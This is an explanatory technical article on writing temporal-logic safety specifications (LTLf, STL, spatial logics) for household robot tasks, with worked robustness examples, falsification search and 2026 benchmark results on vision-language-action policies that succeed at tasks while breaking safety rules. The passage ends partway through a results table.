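# Writing temporal-logic safety specifications for manipulation and household robot tasks

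## What is a temporal-logic safety specification, and why does a failure search need one?

A temporal-logic safety specification is a rule about how a robot's behaviour may unfold over time, written as a formula that a program can check. Rules such as "never bring the knife within 30 centimetres of a person" and "do not start pouring until a cup stands under the spout" can be written this way. Temporal logic is ordinary true-or-false logic with a few extra operators for time, such as "always" and "until". The formula classifies each run of the robot as acceptable or unacceptable, but leaves open how the robot moves and what software controls it.

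Computer scientists have worked with such formulas since the 1970s, when Amir Pnueli brought linear temporal logic (LTL) into system design as a language for describing how programs should behave. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, distinguish verification, which checks whether every behaviour a system can produce obeys the formula, from monitoring, which checks a single recorded behaviour. Full verification is mostly infeasible for a robot in a kitchen. Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues, in *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, point out that the problem is undecidable even for simple systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, which means that no algorithm can settle every case. Monitoring avoids this problem, but its results cover only the runs that were recorded. A failure search chooses which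 runs to monitor, with the aim of finding ones that violate the formula.

### Traces, predicates and three operators

The checking program, called a monitor, reads a trace, the time-stamped record of one run. A trace can hold signals, which are numbers such as a distance or a force sampled over time, or it can list the propositions that are true at each step. A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the knife is in the gripper". Propositions need not be about the robot. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give the example "There is a cup on the table", which can become false because a person picks up the cup while the robot stands still.

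A predicate is a basic test that turns numbers in the state into a truth value, such as "contact force is below 140 N." That limit comes from *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026), which applies it to a simulated arm putting a bowl into a drawer. The paper describes a tool, also called SPECOLA, for attaching monitors to robot simulators.

Temporal-logic specifications mainly use three operators. G, for "globally", means always, so G (blade more than 0.30 m from every person) holds if the condition is true at every moment of the run. F, for "finally", means eventually, so F (hob off) holds if the hob is off at some moment, however late. U means until, so (gripper closed) U (cup on the table) holds if the cup reaches the table at some point and the gripper stays closed until then.

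The formal "until" is stricter than the English word because A U B requires B to happen. So (not pouring) U (cup under spout) fails on a run in which no cup ever arrives, even if the robot never pours. An author who only wants to forbid early pouring has to write "(not pouring) U (cup under spout), or G (not pouring)".

Operators can also be nested, as in G (water on floor → F floor dry), where the arrow means "if ... then". This formula requires the floor to be dry at some point after every spill. Tumova and colleagues list this request-and-response pattern among the standard ones, along with chains of "until" that require several events to occur in a fixed order.

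### From a verdict to a number

LTL has no clock, so its "eventually" is satisfied whether a hob turns off after a minute or after a week. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which puts time bounds on the operators and works directly on real-valued signals. In STL, F with the subscript [0,60] means "at some moment in the next 60 seconds".

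An STL formula is either a predicate of the form f(x) ≥ 0, where f is a function of the state x, or is built from other formulas by putting "not" in front of one or by joining two with "and" or with "until" and a time interval I. The other operators are defined from these. "A or B" is short for "not (not A and not B)", "eventually B" is short for "true until B", and "always B" is short for "not eventually not B". A force limit such as "force is at most 140 N" can be written as the predicate 140 − force ≥ 0.

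This rearranging pays off, because the left-hand side is already a margin. If the force is 120 N, then 140 − force is 20, and the test passes with 20 N to spare. The robustness of a formula, written ρ, carries such margins upwards through the operators until the whole formula has one signed number. The rules run in parallel with the rules for true and false:

| Formula | Holds at time t if | Robustness at time t |
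|---|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x) is zero or more at t | the value of f(x) at t |
| not A | A fails at t | −ρ(A) |
| A and B | both hold at t | the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| A or B | at least one holds at t | the larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| always A, within I | A holds at every moment of I, counted from t | the minimum of ρ(A) over those moments |
| eventually A, within I | A holds at some moment of I, counted from t | the maximum of ρ(A) over those moments |
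| A until B, within I | B holds at some moment of I, and A holds from t up to that moment | for each moment of I, the smaller of ρ(B) there and the lowest ρ(A) before it; then the maximum of these |

This way of scoring a trace comes from *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009), which developed it for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. Donzé and Maler restated it for STL a year later. The formula holds if the score is positive and fails if it is negative. Fainekos and Pappas note that a score of zero doesn't settle whether the formula holds, because the score is the same whether the formula requires "more than" a threshold or "at least" that threshold.

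In SPECOLA, G and F by convention refer to a past window that ends at the present step, so G means "has held throughout that window". *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a paper on another monitoring tool, explains that backward-looking formulas suit a monitor that has to report while the robot is still moving, because they need only samples that have already arrived.

### A knife and a margin of five centimetres

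In an invented run, a robot carries a knife across a kitchen for five one-second steps, and the simulator logs three signals. The last row of the table is the distance minus the required clearance of 0.30 m.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from blade to nearest person (m) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Blade angle (degrees) | 10 | 20 | 25 | 40 | 15 |
| Contact force (N) | 0 | 0 | 30 | 120 | 0 |
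| Distance minus 0.30 m | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The rule "always more than 0.30 m away" takes the minimum of the last row, so its robustness is 0.05 m, set by step 3. If the rule required 0.40 m of clearance, the same trace would score −0.05 m and break it. An "eventually" rule takes the maximum instead. "Between three and four seconds after the first step, the blade is at some moment more than 0.70 m away" covers steps 4 and 5, where the margins are −0.20 m and 0.10 m, so its robustness is 0.10 m. The force rule, "always below 140 N", has a robustness of 20 N because of the 120 N reading at step 4. Joining the distance and force rules with "and" would mean taking the smaller of 0.05 m and 20 N, which requires a common scale.

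The value 0.05 m means that the verdict would stay the same if every distance in the table were off by less than 5 centimetres, in any direction and by a different amount at each step. So a distance sensor with errors below 5 centimetres could not have turned a violation into this pass. Fainekos and Pappas motivate the construction with two signals that both meet a rule of the form "after a drop below −10, rise above 10 within 2 time units". One meets it comfortably and the other barely, and a little random noise makes the second one fail.

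For the knife rule the guarantee is also exact, because taking 5 centimetres off the value at step 3 removes all the clearance. Fainekos and Pappas prove that this holds for satisfied formulas built only from "and" and "always". If the formula includes "or" and "eventually", the robustness can understate the true margin. In their example, a signal stays at 0 under the rule "always either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1". The signal would have to move by 2 to break the rule, but the robustness is 1. The error is on the cautious side, which is right for a safety rule, but it means that two formulas with the same meaning can give the same trace different robustness values.

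The 0.05 m doesn't show how long the blade stayed close. A robot that held it 0.35 m from somebody's face for all five steps would get the same score as one that passed by once at that distance. The score can also miss lateness. Donzé and Maler compare three signals that reach the same peak inside a time window. The first stays positive for much of the window, the second has a brief spike, and the third barely meets the deadline. All three get equal robustness, although a slight delay would make the third one fail. Donzé and Maler therefore define a second measure, time robustness, which is how far events could shift earlier or later before the verdict changed.

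Yamaguchi and colleagues note that in discrete time a monitor evaluates the formula only at the sampled instants. It can therefore miss a violation between samples. In the knife run, if the relative speed of person and blade can exceed 0.25 m/s, which is slow for a human arm, the blade could come within 0.30 m of the person after step 3 and be back at 0.50 m by step 4. One sample per second is therefore too coarse for a task with a knife. Fainekos and Pappas give conditions under which a discrete-time result carries over to the continuous motion. The main one is that the signal must not stray further between two samples than the computed robustness.

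### What makes a property a safety property

The word "safety" has a technical meaning here that only partly overlaps with the everyday one. In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Vardi (2010) define a safety property as one where every violating run has a bad prefix. A bad prefix is a finite opening stretch of a run after which every possible continuation violates the property. They take the definition from a 1985 paper by Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider.

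The simplest case is "always p", whose bad prefixes are the finite prefixes in which p fails at least once. Under the stricter clearance of 0.40 m, steps 1 to 3 of the knife run form a bad prefix, because the distance at step 3 is 0.35 m and nothing the robot does at steps 4 and 5 can undo that violation.

"Eventually put the knife down" is a liveness property, because no finite record can refute it. A robot that has carried the knife for an hour might still put it down in the next minute. Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property, because "put the knife down within 60 seconds" is permanently violated if the robot is still holding the knife after 60 seconds. The strict version of the pouring rule, (not pouring) U (cup under spout), is not a safety property either, because as long as the robot hasn't poured, the cup might still arrive later. Adding "or never pours" makes it one, and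 the bad prefixes are then exactly those in which the robot poured before the cup was under the spout.

So a rule that matters for human safety, such as turning off the hob, may fail the bad-prefix test until somebody adds a time bound, while "never open the left-hand drawer" passes even if the drawer holds napkins. Real rollouts (single executions of a robot policy on a task) do end, and a formula in LTLf, a version of LTL for finite sequences, is evaluated at the last step. But the test is still useful to an author, because if a rule has bad prefixes, a monitor can raise the alarm during the run, and the engineer gets a short recording that ends at the fault.

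### How a search uses the number

Falsification is a search over initial conditions or disturbances for a run that violates a formula. Deshmukh and colleagues, three of whom worked at Toyota, describe the practice it was meant to replace, in which control engineers chose test inputs by experience, ran a limited number of simulations and checked the outputs by eye. The first benefit of a specification is that a program can do the checking, judging ten thousand runs overnight by the same standard.

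The specification also gives the search a score to minimise. Deshmukh and colleagues treat falsification as finding the permitted input whose simulated output has the lowest score, where the score is positive when the requirement holds and negative when it fails. STL robustness is one such score. Their algorithm picks an input, simulates it and computes the score. It then tries a sample of neighbouring inputs, each differing from the current one in a single value, and moves to the one with the lowest score. It stops when a score falls below zero.

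In the knife example, suppose the search can change only where the person stands along the counter (this scenario is also invented). The run in the table scored 0.05 m. Moving the person 10 cm towards the sink raises the score to 0.11 m, while moving them 10 cm towards the hob lowers it to 0.02 m. The search keeps the lower-scoring position and moves the person another 10 cm towards the hob. The score falls to −0.03 m, meaning the blade passed 0.27 m from the person, so the search has found a counterexample after four simulations.

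If the same search receives only verdicts, the first three simulations all return "holds". These results give no reason to favour the hob over the sink, so the search can only guess. Donzé and Maler make the same complaint about any test of the form x ≤ c, because a true-or-false result treats a value slightly above c and a value far above it as the same violation. It also fails to distinguish values just below c from values far below it. A failure search spends nearly all its time on runs that pass, so if every pass looks the same, it has nothing to guide it until it finds a failure by chance.

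An engineer could also write a penalty function by hand to produce such a number, and the algorithm of Deshmukh and colleagues would accept it. The advantage of STL is that the sign of the score always agrees with the verdict, by construction, and that the rules in the table extend the score to any combination of clauses. A hand-written penalty with several weighted terms lacks this guarantee and can easily give a good score to a run that keeps its distance but exceeds the force limit.

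Even with a good score, the search can get stuck at a position where every neighbour is worse but no violation has occurred. Deshmukh and colleagues deal with this by restarting from random inputs and occasionally accepting a worse neighbour. They also keep a list of inputs already tried to avoid simulating them twice. Another tool, S-TaLiRo, offers several optimisers, including simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method, and Breach uses the Nelder–Mead simplex method. With any of these methods, a search that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists, because there may still be one at a position it never tried.

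### Why kitchens are harder than engines

Falsification was developed on problems in driving, flight control and the underlying machinery. The largest test in the paper by Deshmukh and colleagues is a prototype controller for a car's powertrain. These problems suit the method because a quantity such as speed or following distance has a value at every instant, and a small change of input usually changes it only a little. The search fails when outputs don't respond this way. Deshmukh and colleagues report that when outputs are Boolean, or depend closely on Boolean conditions inside the model, the function the search minimizes has plateaus with narrow valleys in them.

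This is normal in manipulation, where contact force is zero until two things touch. A run in which the blade misses the edge of the counter by a millimetre has the same 140 N margin as one in which it misses by a metre, so the force rule gives the search the same value for most of the runs it will try. In SPECOLA, the contact signal may not even exist at first. When Mensah and Kress-Gazit list what a monitor can observe in the drawer task, the category for robot contacts is empty, and entries appear only as the robot touches things.

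The search space is also larger than in driving. Deshmukh and colleagues find that the number of candidate inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, and every movable object in a kitchen adds a position and an orientation. The rules are also harder to define. Following distance is the same quantity for any car in front, but a clearance rule for blades must cover the bread knife and not the wooden spoon, and the residents will have given the robot that rule as a vague instruction like "be careful with that".

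## Which logic suits which household safety rule?

"Be careful with that" can turn into different kinds of rules. "Close the jar before lifting it" constrains the order of events, "keep contact force under a limit" constrains an amount, "let a released object settle within two seconds" sets a deadline, and "never hold a full cup above a laptop" constrains the position of one object relative to another. Researchers designed LTLf, STL and the spatial logics for different problems, so a rule that takes one line in one of them can be clumsy or impossible to write in another.

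### Order of events: LTLf

LTLf has the same operators as LTL but evaluates them on a finite trace, so "A until B" requires B to become true by the last step. F and G are defined from "until" as before. "Next A", written X A, holds at a step if there is a following step and A is true there. *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (Muvvala, Wells and colleagues, 2024) uses LTLf for a robot arm because the arm's tasks have to finish in finite time.

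Some formulas change meaning when the trace is finite. In ordinary LTL, G F A means that A keeps recurring forever, and Tumova and colleagues use it for a robot that patrols a building. On a finite trace, G F A holds exactly when A is true at the final step, because "eventually A", "always A" and plain "A" are equivalent at that step. An author who copies G F (robot checks the hob) from a patrol specification therefore only requires the robot to check the hob at the final step.

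The jar rule needs an "until" that doesn't require the jar ever to be closed. In the pouring rule, we handled this by adding "or never pours". This combination is common enough to have its own operator, weak until, written A W B, which means "A until B, or always A". Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the rule as (jar on table) W (jar closed) in *ManiGuard*, a benchmark of 200 simulated household tasks. A further clause requires the jar to stay upright and off the floor.

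A compiler turns the formula into a deterministic finite automaton. This is a fixed list of states with a table that gives the next state for each combination of true propositions. The jar formula needs three states, which could be labelled "waiting", "done" and "violated":

- In "waiting", a closed jar leads to "done", an open jar on the table leads back to "waiting", and an open jar off the table leads to "violated".
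- In "done", every combination leads back to "done".
- In "violated", every combination leads back to "violated".

A state is absorbing if the automaton can't leave it. If the robot lifts the open jar at step 40 and shuts the lid in mid-air at step 60, the automaton enters the "violated" state at step 40 and stays there. Steps 1 to 40 are the shortest bad prefix of this run.

Peng and colleagues build one automaton per clause before the robot moves. During the run, the monitor only looks up one transition per clause at each step, and it reports which clause was violated and at which step. The simulation continues after a violation, so the robot may still finish its task. A violation that occurs before the robot has touched anything doesn't count against it, because the starting scene caused the violation.

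A robot that closes the jar, opens it again and then lifts it satisfies the formula, because the automaton enters its "done" state when the jar first closes and stops checking. The benchmark's rule for a separate lid, (container on table) W (lid on container), has the same problem if the lid slides off on the way. An invariant such as G (jar off the table → jar closed) fixes this because it applies at every step. Muvvala and colleagues write an ordering rule for a block arch as an invariant, requiring that the top block is never in place unless both supports are. An invariant is the better choice when a person might pull out a support later.

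An invariant works only if the earlier event leaves a lasting state that a sensor can read. Washing a gripper after it has touched raw chicken may leave no visible trace, so the monitor must record the wash. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of temporal safety rules for simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks, includes this case. Its rule is that after contamination, the robot must touch nothing clean until it has sanitised.

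### Weak until and idle robots

Peng and colleagues argue for W over the strong "until" because the strong version requires the jar to be closed at some point, so a robot that sits still for the whole episode breaks a safety rule. Some of the policies they test often finish a run without touching a task object, and all those runs would count as dangerous. The success score already records doing nothing as a task failure.

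The benchmark's released files nevertheless write the operator as U. This causes no problem inside the benchmark, because the monitor reports only bad prefixes, and strong and weak "until" have the same ones. But a standard LTLf tool evaluates the whole trace at its end, so anyone who pastes the formula into one will get a violation for every run in which the open jar stays on the table.

### Counting more than one violation

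An absorbing state is awkward for rules that a robot can break more than once. Huang and colleagues discuss the rule G (object grasped → (grasp stable U object released)). After the first slip, the automaton stays in the absorbing state, so it can't show whether the robot regained its grip, how long the instability lasted or whether the grasp became unstable again.

Their solution is to pair each rule with a recovery formula, which describes what counts as being back to normal. When the automaton enters the absorbing state, the monitor logs a violation and starts tracking the recovery formula. Once the recovery condition is met, the monitor resets the automaton to its initial state so that it can detect the next violation. The monitor can then report how many violations a run contained and how long they lasted. This matters a good deal for collisions because, in the kitchen tasks, rollouts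 that broke the collision rule at least once did so between 3.1 and 4.5 times on average, depending on the policy.

The recovery condition needs as much care as the rule itself. If it is too easy to satisfy, the monitor counts one unsteady grip as a dozen violations, and if it is too hard, the monitor never resets and records only the first violation. The printed condition for grasps requires the object to be both safely grasped and released at the same moment. That is hard to satisfy unless "released" means the instant the fingers open, and "or" would fit the paper's account of a regained grip better than "and".

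### When the episode ends first

In LTLf, "eventually" means "before the trace ends". The release rule in SafeManip is G (object released → F object settled). Suppose the robot lets go of a cup one step before the simulator stops. The cup hasn't settled, so the formula is false, although nothing has gone wrong. If the robot releases the cup early in a long episode, the cup could roll around for a minute before settling and the formula would still be true.

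The verdict therefore depends partly on when the simulator stops. Peng and colleagues end a rollout once the goal has held for 10 consecutive steps, which is half a second at their control rate of 20 steps per second. Otherwise it runs to a limit of between 1,100 and 5,700 steps, depending on the type of task. If a goal were met as the robot let go of an object, the rollout would end only a quarter of the way through the window of a two-second settling rule. They avoid this problem because none of their released clauses requires anything to happen eventually.

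A time bound doesn't remove the problem either. *SpaTiaL* (Pek, Schuppe and colleagues, 2023), a logic for the positions of objects, cuts a time window short where the trace ends. This makes "eventually within two seconds" harder to satisfy, because there are fewer steps at which the event can occur, and "always for two seconds" easier, because there are fewer at which the condition can fail. The simplest remedy is to keep the simulator running for two seconds after the robot has finished. If that isn't possible, the monitor should return "undecided" for any window that extends past the end of the trace.

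### Amounts and deadlines: STL

In STL, the force rule is G (140 − force ≥ 0). An LTLf author can write G (force acceptable), but then the program that labels the steps has to compare the force with 140 N. Readings of 5 N and 139 N produce the same trace, so the margin can't be computed from it.

STL can also express the deadline, as G (released → F[0,2] speed below 1 cm/s), where the speed limit is only an illustration. A bouncing cup would satisfy this formula because it is momentarily still at the top of its bounce. Changing the part after the arrow to F[0,2] G[0,0.5] (speed below 1 cm/s) requires half a second of stillness that begins within the two seconds.

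LTLf has no clock, but an author can count steps. At 20 steps per second, two seconds is 40 steps, so the requirement becomes "settled, or next settled, or next next settled" and so on, with up to 40 nested X operators. The automaton then needs about 40 states just to count, and the formula becomes wrong if the sampling rate changes. An author can instead put a timer in the labelling program and have it set a proposition such as "released more than two seconds ago and still moving". This keeps the formula short, but the two-second limit is then in code that a reader of the formula won't see.

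STL is weak where LTLf is strong, on events that have no size. "Released" is either true or false. To use it in STL, an author has to code it as a signal that is 1 at a release and 0 otherwise, and test whether the signal minus 0.5 is positive. The robustness of "released → settled" is the larger of two numbers, 0.5 minus the signal and the margin for settling. With a speed limit of 0.01 m/s, this gives:

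| What happens in the run | Robustness |
|---|---|
| The robot releases nothing | 0.5 |
| A released cup slows to 0.004 m/s in time | 0.006 |
| A released cup keeps rolling at 0.8 m/s | −0.5 |
| A released cup keeps rolling at 2 m/s | −0.5 |

Every verdict is correct, but the scores depend on a coding choice that has nothing to do with safety. The run where nothing happened scores about eighty times higher than the run where the robot put the cup down properly. The two rolling cups get the same score because the coding cuts off anything below −0.5. If the release were coded as 0 and 100, with the test at 50, the run without a release would score 50 and the rolling cups would score −0.79 and −1.99.

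Some events can be defined by a measurable quantity. In ManiGuard, "closed" depends on the jar's hinge angle, and "on the table" could be defined by height. The jar rule can then be written in STL as G (height above table at most 1 cm, or hinge angle at most 5°), again with invented thresholds. "Sanitised" has no such quantity. Tumova and colleagues recommend LTL for discrete tasks and STL for continuous motion, with metric temporal logic as a compromise. Metric temporal logic adds time intervals to the operators but keeps true-or-false propositions, so it suits deadlines on events when nobody needs a margin.

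### Above, inside and left of

A specification writer could express the laptop rule in plain STL, but would have to work out the geometry by hand. Pek and colleagues supply a library of spatial relations for this purpose, and describe their logic as a fragment of STL over discrete time. They represent every object as a convex shape or a set of convex shapes. A mug, for example, is represented by two cylinders, one for its inside and one for its outside, plus three blocks for the handle.

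"Close to" uses the signed distance between two shapes, which is the gap between their surfaces or, if they overlap, the negative of the distance needed to separate them. The margin is the permitted distance minus the signed distance. "Inside" holds if every point of one shape lies within the other, and its margin is the depth of the inner shape's shallowest point. "Left of" compares the intervals two objects cover along a horizontal axis. If a fork's right edge is at 22 cm and the plate's left edge is at 25 cm, the fork is left of the plate with a margin of 3 cm. Whoever writes the specification has to choose the axis, since the robot's left may be the diner's right.

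In *NL2SpaTiaL*, Luo, Liang and colleagues (2025) use these formulas to filter motions proposed by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They give simpler margins for round objects. An orange with a radius of 4 cm, lying 3 cm off-centre in a bowl with a radius of 10 cm, is inside by (10 − 1) − (3 + 4) = 2 cm if the specification writer reserves 1 cm at the rim. Their "close to" measures from centre to centre, whereas Pek and colleagues measure between surfaces. A cup 1 cm from the side of a 35 cm laptop is more than 20 cm away when measured between centres, so a threshold chosen for one definition can't be reused for the other.

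Pek and colleagues define "above" as "not fully below", so an object can count as above another while standing next to it. Suppose a laptop on a table occupies heights from 75 to 77 cm, and a cup beside it occupies heights from 75 to 85 cm. The margin for "cup above laptop" is the top of the cup minus the bottom of the laptop, or 10 cm, so it is true. "Laptop below cup" is stricter because it requires the whole laptop to be lower than the whole cup. Its margin is the bottom of the cup minus the top of the laptop, or −2 cm, so it is false. "Right of" is loose in the same way as "above", meaning "not fully left of".

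Both relations compare only heights, so neither requires the cup to be over the laptop. The specification also has to require that the two objects overlap on both horizontal axes. Suppose the robot holds the cup over the keyboard with the cup's base at 95 cm, which gives a height margin of 18 cm. Moving the cup 15 cm along the laptop's width or 14 cm along its depth would clear the laptop. The margin for "over the laptop" is the smallest of these three distances, 14 cm, so "never over the laptop" scores −14 cm, meaning the cup has to move 14 cm to satisfy the rule.

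If the robot then puts the cup down on the keyboard, the height margin becomes zero. Pek and colleagues count a score of zero as satisfied, and negating zero still gives zero, so "over the laptop" and "not over the laptop" both hold. A robot that rests a full cup on the laptop would therefore satisfy the rule. Adding a one-centimetre tolerance to the height test fixes this.

That leaves "held" and "full", which aren't spatial relations. In a simulator that models liquids, an author could treat the coffee as an object inside the cup, but on a real robot, a camera at table height can't see into a mug.

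The lecture slides *Cyber-Physical Systems* present STREL, the spatio-temporal reach and escape logic, which treats space as a graph of connected places. One example requires that a sensor network always contain a path along which every sensor has enough battery. The same form would suit "never block a person's way to the door", with patches of floor as the places, but it is a poor fit for a rule about a cup and a laptop.

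Yang and Deshmukh describe STQL, a logic that the monitoring tool PerceMon applies to camera data, in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*. Its formulas refer to the boxes that a detector draws around objects, including their class, area, position and distance, and the detector's confidence. The positions are in the image, where a laptop at the back of a table appears higher than a cup at the front, so STQL is more useful for checking the detections on which the laptop rule depends than for stating the rule itself. For example, it can check that a confidently detected cup doesn't vanish from the next frame.

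*Specification mining and automated task planning for autonomous robots* (2020) uses a graph-based spatial temporal logic and notes that many combinations of spatial and temporal operators are undecidable. This is a serious problem for a planner that must find a behaviour satisfying the formula, but not for a monitor.

### Rules inside the planner

A planner can enforce some rules before the robot moves. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, describes a task by its objects, its actions and what each action requires and changes. Its third version, PDDL3, lets an author attach constraints to the whole plan. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use "always" and "forall" to write the rule that no block may ever rest on a fragile block. They use the OPTIC planner to find plans that obey such constraints, and a separate program, VAL, to check each plan.

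The jar rule fits PDDL3 well because the "sometime-before" operator can require that, if the jar is ever lifted, it was closed at some earlier point. As with weak until, a plan that never lifts the jar satisfies the rule.

The laptop rule fits badly because a plan describes only the states before and after a step such as "move cup to sink", and the cup may pass over the laptop in between. Rules about force have the same problem, because force arises during the motion. Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty (2008) add that no plan can cover every contingency, so their system checks temporal-logic formulas while the plan runs, using the same description of the domain as the planner.

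### Choosing a logic for each clause

The table sets the four rules side by side, with SpaTiaL standing for the spatial logics.

| | LTLf | STL | SpaTiaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the jar before lifting it | (on table) W (closed) | Possible if hinge angle and height replace the events | Order is easy; "closed" has to become a relation between lid and jar |
| Keep contact force under a limit | G (force acceptable), with the limit applied beforehand | G (140 − force ≥ 0) | No relation for force |
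| Settle within two seconds of release | 40 nested "next" operators at 20 steps per second, or a hidden timer | G (released → F[0,2] G[0,0.5] speed below 1 cm/s) | Has time bounds, but no relation for speed |
| Never hold a full cup above a laptop | G not (held and full and over laptop), with "over" worked out beforehand | Possible, with the geometry written by hand | Built-in relations for "over"; "held" and "full" come from elsewhere |
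| Margin | None | Yes, in the units of each predicate; arbitrary for pure events | Yes, in units of length for distances and positions |
| Needed from the sensors | A true-or-false label for every proposition at every step | Time-stamped numbers | Shape, position and orientation of every named object |

It makes sense to choose a logic for each clause rather than for the whole robot, starting from the data the sensors provide. For a clause that involves only events and their order, LTLf is the easiest to write and check, and weak until is the right default for "not before". For a clause that limits a measured quantity or sets a deadline in seconds, STL is better. A clause about where objects are should use spatial relations that the specification writer has each tested on a few simple scenes, such as a cup beside a laptop.

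Most household specifications will then be mixed, as the laptop rule is. The simplest approach is to run automata and STL monitors side by side on the same trace and report a result for each clause. Pek and colleagues combine the two more closely. They replace each spatial relation with a proposition, compile the resulting LTLf formula into an automaton, and use the automaton to choose which relation the robot should bring about next. The margin of that relation then guides the motion. The translation works only for formulas without time bounds or "next". Lindemann and Dimarogonas take a similar approach in *Efficient Automata-based Planning and Control under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, for a fragment of STL that includes time intervals.

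Falsification, the search for runs that violate a rule, is another reason to mix logics. If a jar counts as on the table up to a height of 1 cm, an automaton returns "no violation" both for an open jar that the robot raises by 0.9 cm and for a jar that nobody has touched, so its output can't guide the search toward a violation. An author can keep the LTLf clause for the verdict and use an STL version based on hinge angle and height for the search. The two versions should agree on every recorded run, and any disagreement points to a mistake in a formula, a threshold or the labelling program.

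## Do robot policies that finish their tasks obey such rules?

Robotics researchers usually rate a policy by its success rate, the share of rollouts that reach the goal within the time limit. The goal test checks where things end up, so a robot that sweeps the salt off the counter while putting a bottle on a shelf scores the same as one that touches nothing else. In 2026 several groups ran STL and LTLf monitors on thousands of simulated rollouts to see how often a policy finishes its task but breaks a safety rule on the way. They all found such unsafe successes, at rates from 6% of successes to more than half. Much of that spread comes from differences in tasks, rules and denominators.

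### How many successes break a rule

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds STL clauses to two widely used benchmarks without changing their tasks or goal tests. The benchmarks are LIBERO, in which a robot arm moves objects on a table, and RoboCasa-365, in which it works in a simulated kitchen. The clauses cover contact force, bystander objects (things the robot had no reason to move), the tilt of carried objects, slipping grasps, joint torque and collisions of the arm with itself. A rollout is safe if every clause that applies to the task has a robustness of at least zero. The tilt limit, for instance, doesn't apply when the task is to slide a wine bottle into a rack.

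They scored 22,500 rollouts from 24 policies. Eighteen policies ran on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, including three that ran on both. On LIBERO, fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of rollouts, but each still broke a clause in 18 to 28% of them. Few of these unsafe rollouts were failures, since unsafe successes made up 17 to 24% of these policies' rollouts. The safest policy, VLA-Adapter, finished 97.6% of its tasks and broke a clause in 18.0% of its rollouts. On RoboCasa-365, 38 to 56% of each policy's successes were unsafe.

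Most LIBERO violations were contact forces above 200 N or bystander objects pushed more than 5 mm. In the kitchens, the robots also tilted carried objects past 15 degrees in nearly half of the rollouts where the tilt limit applied. Many of the force violations are brief, and the typical one on LIBERO lasts a single control step (50 milliseconds). When Fan and colleagues ignored force peaks lasting only one step, the unsafe share fell to 10–22% of rollouts for the fifteen LIBERO policies and 26–46% of successful rollouts in the kitchens.

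Some of these violations may come from the task or the clause rather than the policy. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful rollout of every policy violated a clause. In 15 of the 58 tasks compared, even the policy with the lowest violation rate violated a clause in at least a fifth of its successful rollouts. Either such a task requires a hard push, in which case the clause should allow it, or the policies share a flaw.

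Huang and colleagues monitored both simulators with LTLf rules and found that human demonstrations in the kitchens broke a rule in 0.73% of checks, compared with 6.6% for the policies. The comparison is rough and favors the humans because the demonstrations are all successful runs, but the tasks alone are unlikely to explain a ninefold gap.

Peng and colleagues built the ManiGuard tasks around their safety rules, so that a robot can finish each task safely or unsafely. Each task has a standard form and four variations (a recoloured object, a reworded instruction, moved objects, a different room). The experiments cover more than 23,000 rollouts. They fine-tuned four policies on demonstrations that the monitor had classified as safe. Even so, 6 to 21% of successes in the standard form broke a rule, depending on the policy.

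This range is lower than the kitchen figures, but one family of tasks brings it down. When the robot had to take an object out from among crowded tableware, no policy broke a rule, and the strongest policies had most of their successes there. Without that family, the published counts give 30 unsafe successes out of 58 for π0 and 12 out of 59 for π0.5, two VLA policies from Physical Intelligence. The rules for the crowded table forbid dropping, toppling and, in some tasks, spilling. They may be easy to follow, or too loose to count a clumsy retrieval as a violation.

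### Successes that don't last

All these figures rely on the benchmark's own success label. Mensah and Kress-Gazit examined that label in a LIBERO task where the robot puts two mugs on two plates. A run counts as a success when each mug touches its plate and the mug's centre is higher than the plate's centre and less than 30 mm from it horizontally. They reran 47 recorded successes of a policy called OpenVLA-OFT, let the policy act for one more second, and monitored G[0,1] (goal), which requires the goal to hold throughout that second. It did in only 16 of the 47 runs. In one run, a mug touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it again by 26.5 mm.

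The other 31 runs aren't necessarily failures, since a robot that lifts a mug may be about to set it down better. On the same task, the benchmark also counted five π0.5 runs as failures although they ended with both mugs resting on their plates, within 4 mm of the threshold. A success label given too early can also end a rollout before a violation happens.

### Safe because idle

A robot that never moves gets a perfect score from a monitor that only checks for violations. Peng and colleagues measured this effect with three off-the-shelf policies that had not been trained on the test tasks. They completed between 0 and 1.8% of the tasks, yet 78 to 83% of their rollouts contained no violation. In half to four-fifths of those clean rollouts, the robot never touched an object that mattered to the task. This is called vacuous satisfaction, meaning that a formula holds only because the situation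 it governs never arose.

The remedy is to look separately at engaged rollouts, those in which any part of the arm touched a task-relevant object. The violation rate over all rollouts equals the share that are engaged multiplied by the violation rate among engaged ones. For off-the-shelf π0.5, this is 0.41 × 0.54, or about 0.22. The table gives the same breakdown before and after fine-tuning for π0.5 and a smaller policy, SmolVLA. Two of the SmolVLA figures, the share engaged after fine-tuning and the violation rate among engaged rollouts before it, follow from the others by division.

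| Policy | Engaged rollouts | Violations, share of all rollouts | Violations, share of engaged rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, off the shelf | 41% | 22.3% | 54% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 84% | 17.5% | 21% |
| SmolVLA, off the shelf | about 33% | 16.8% | about 51% |
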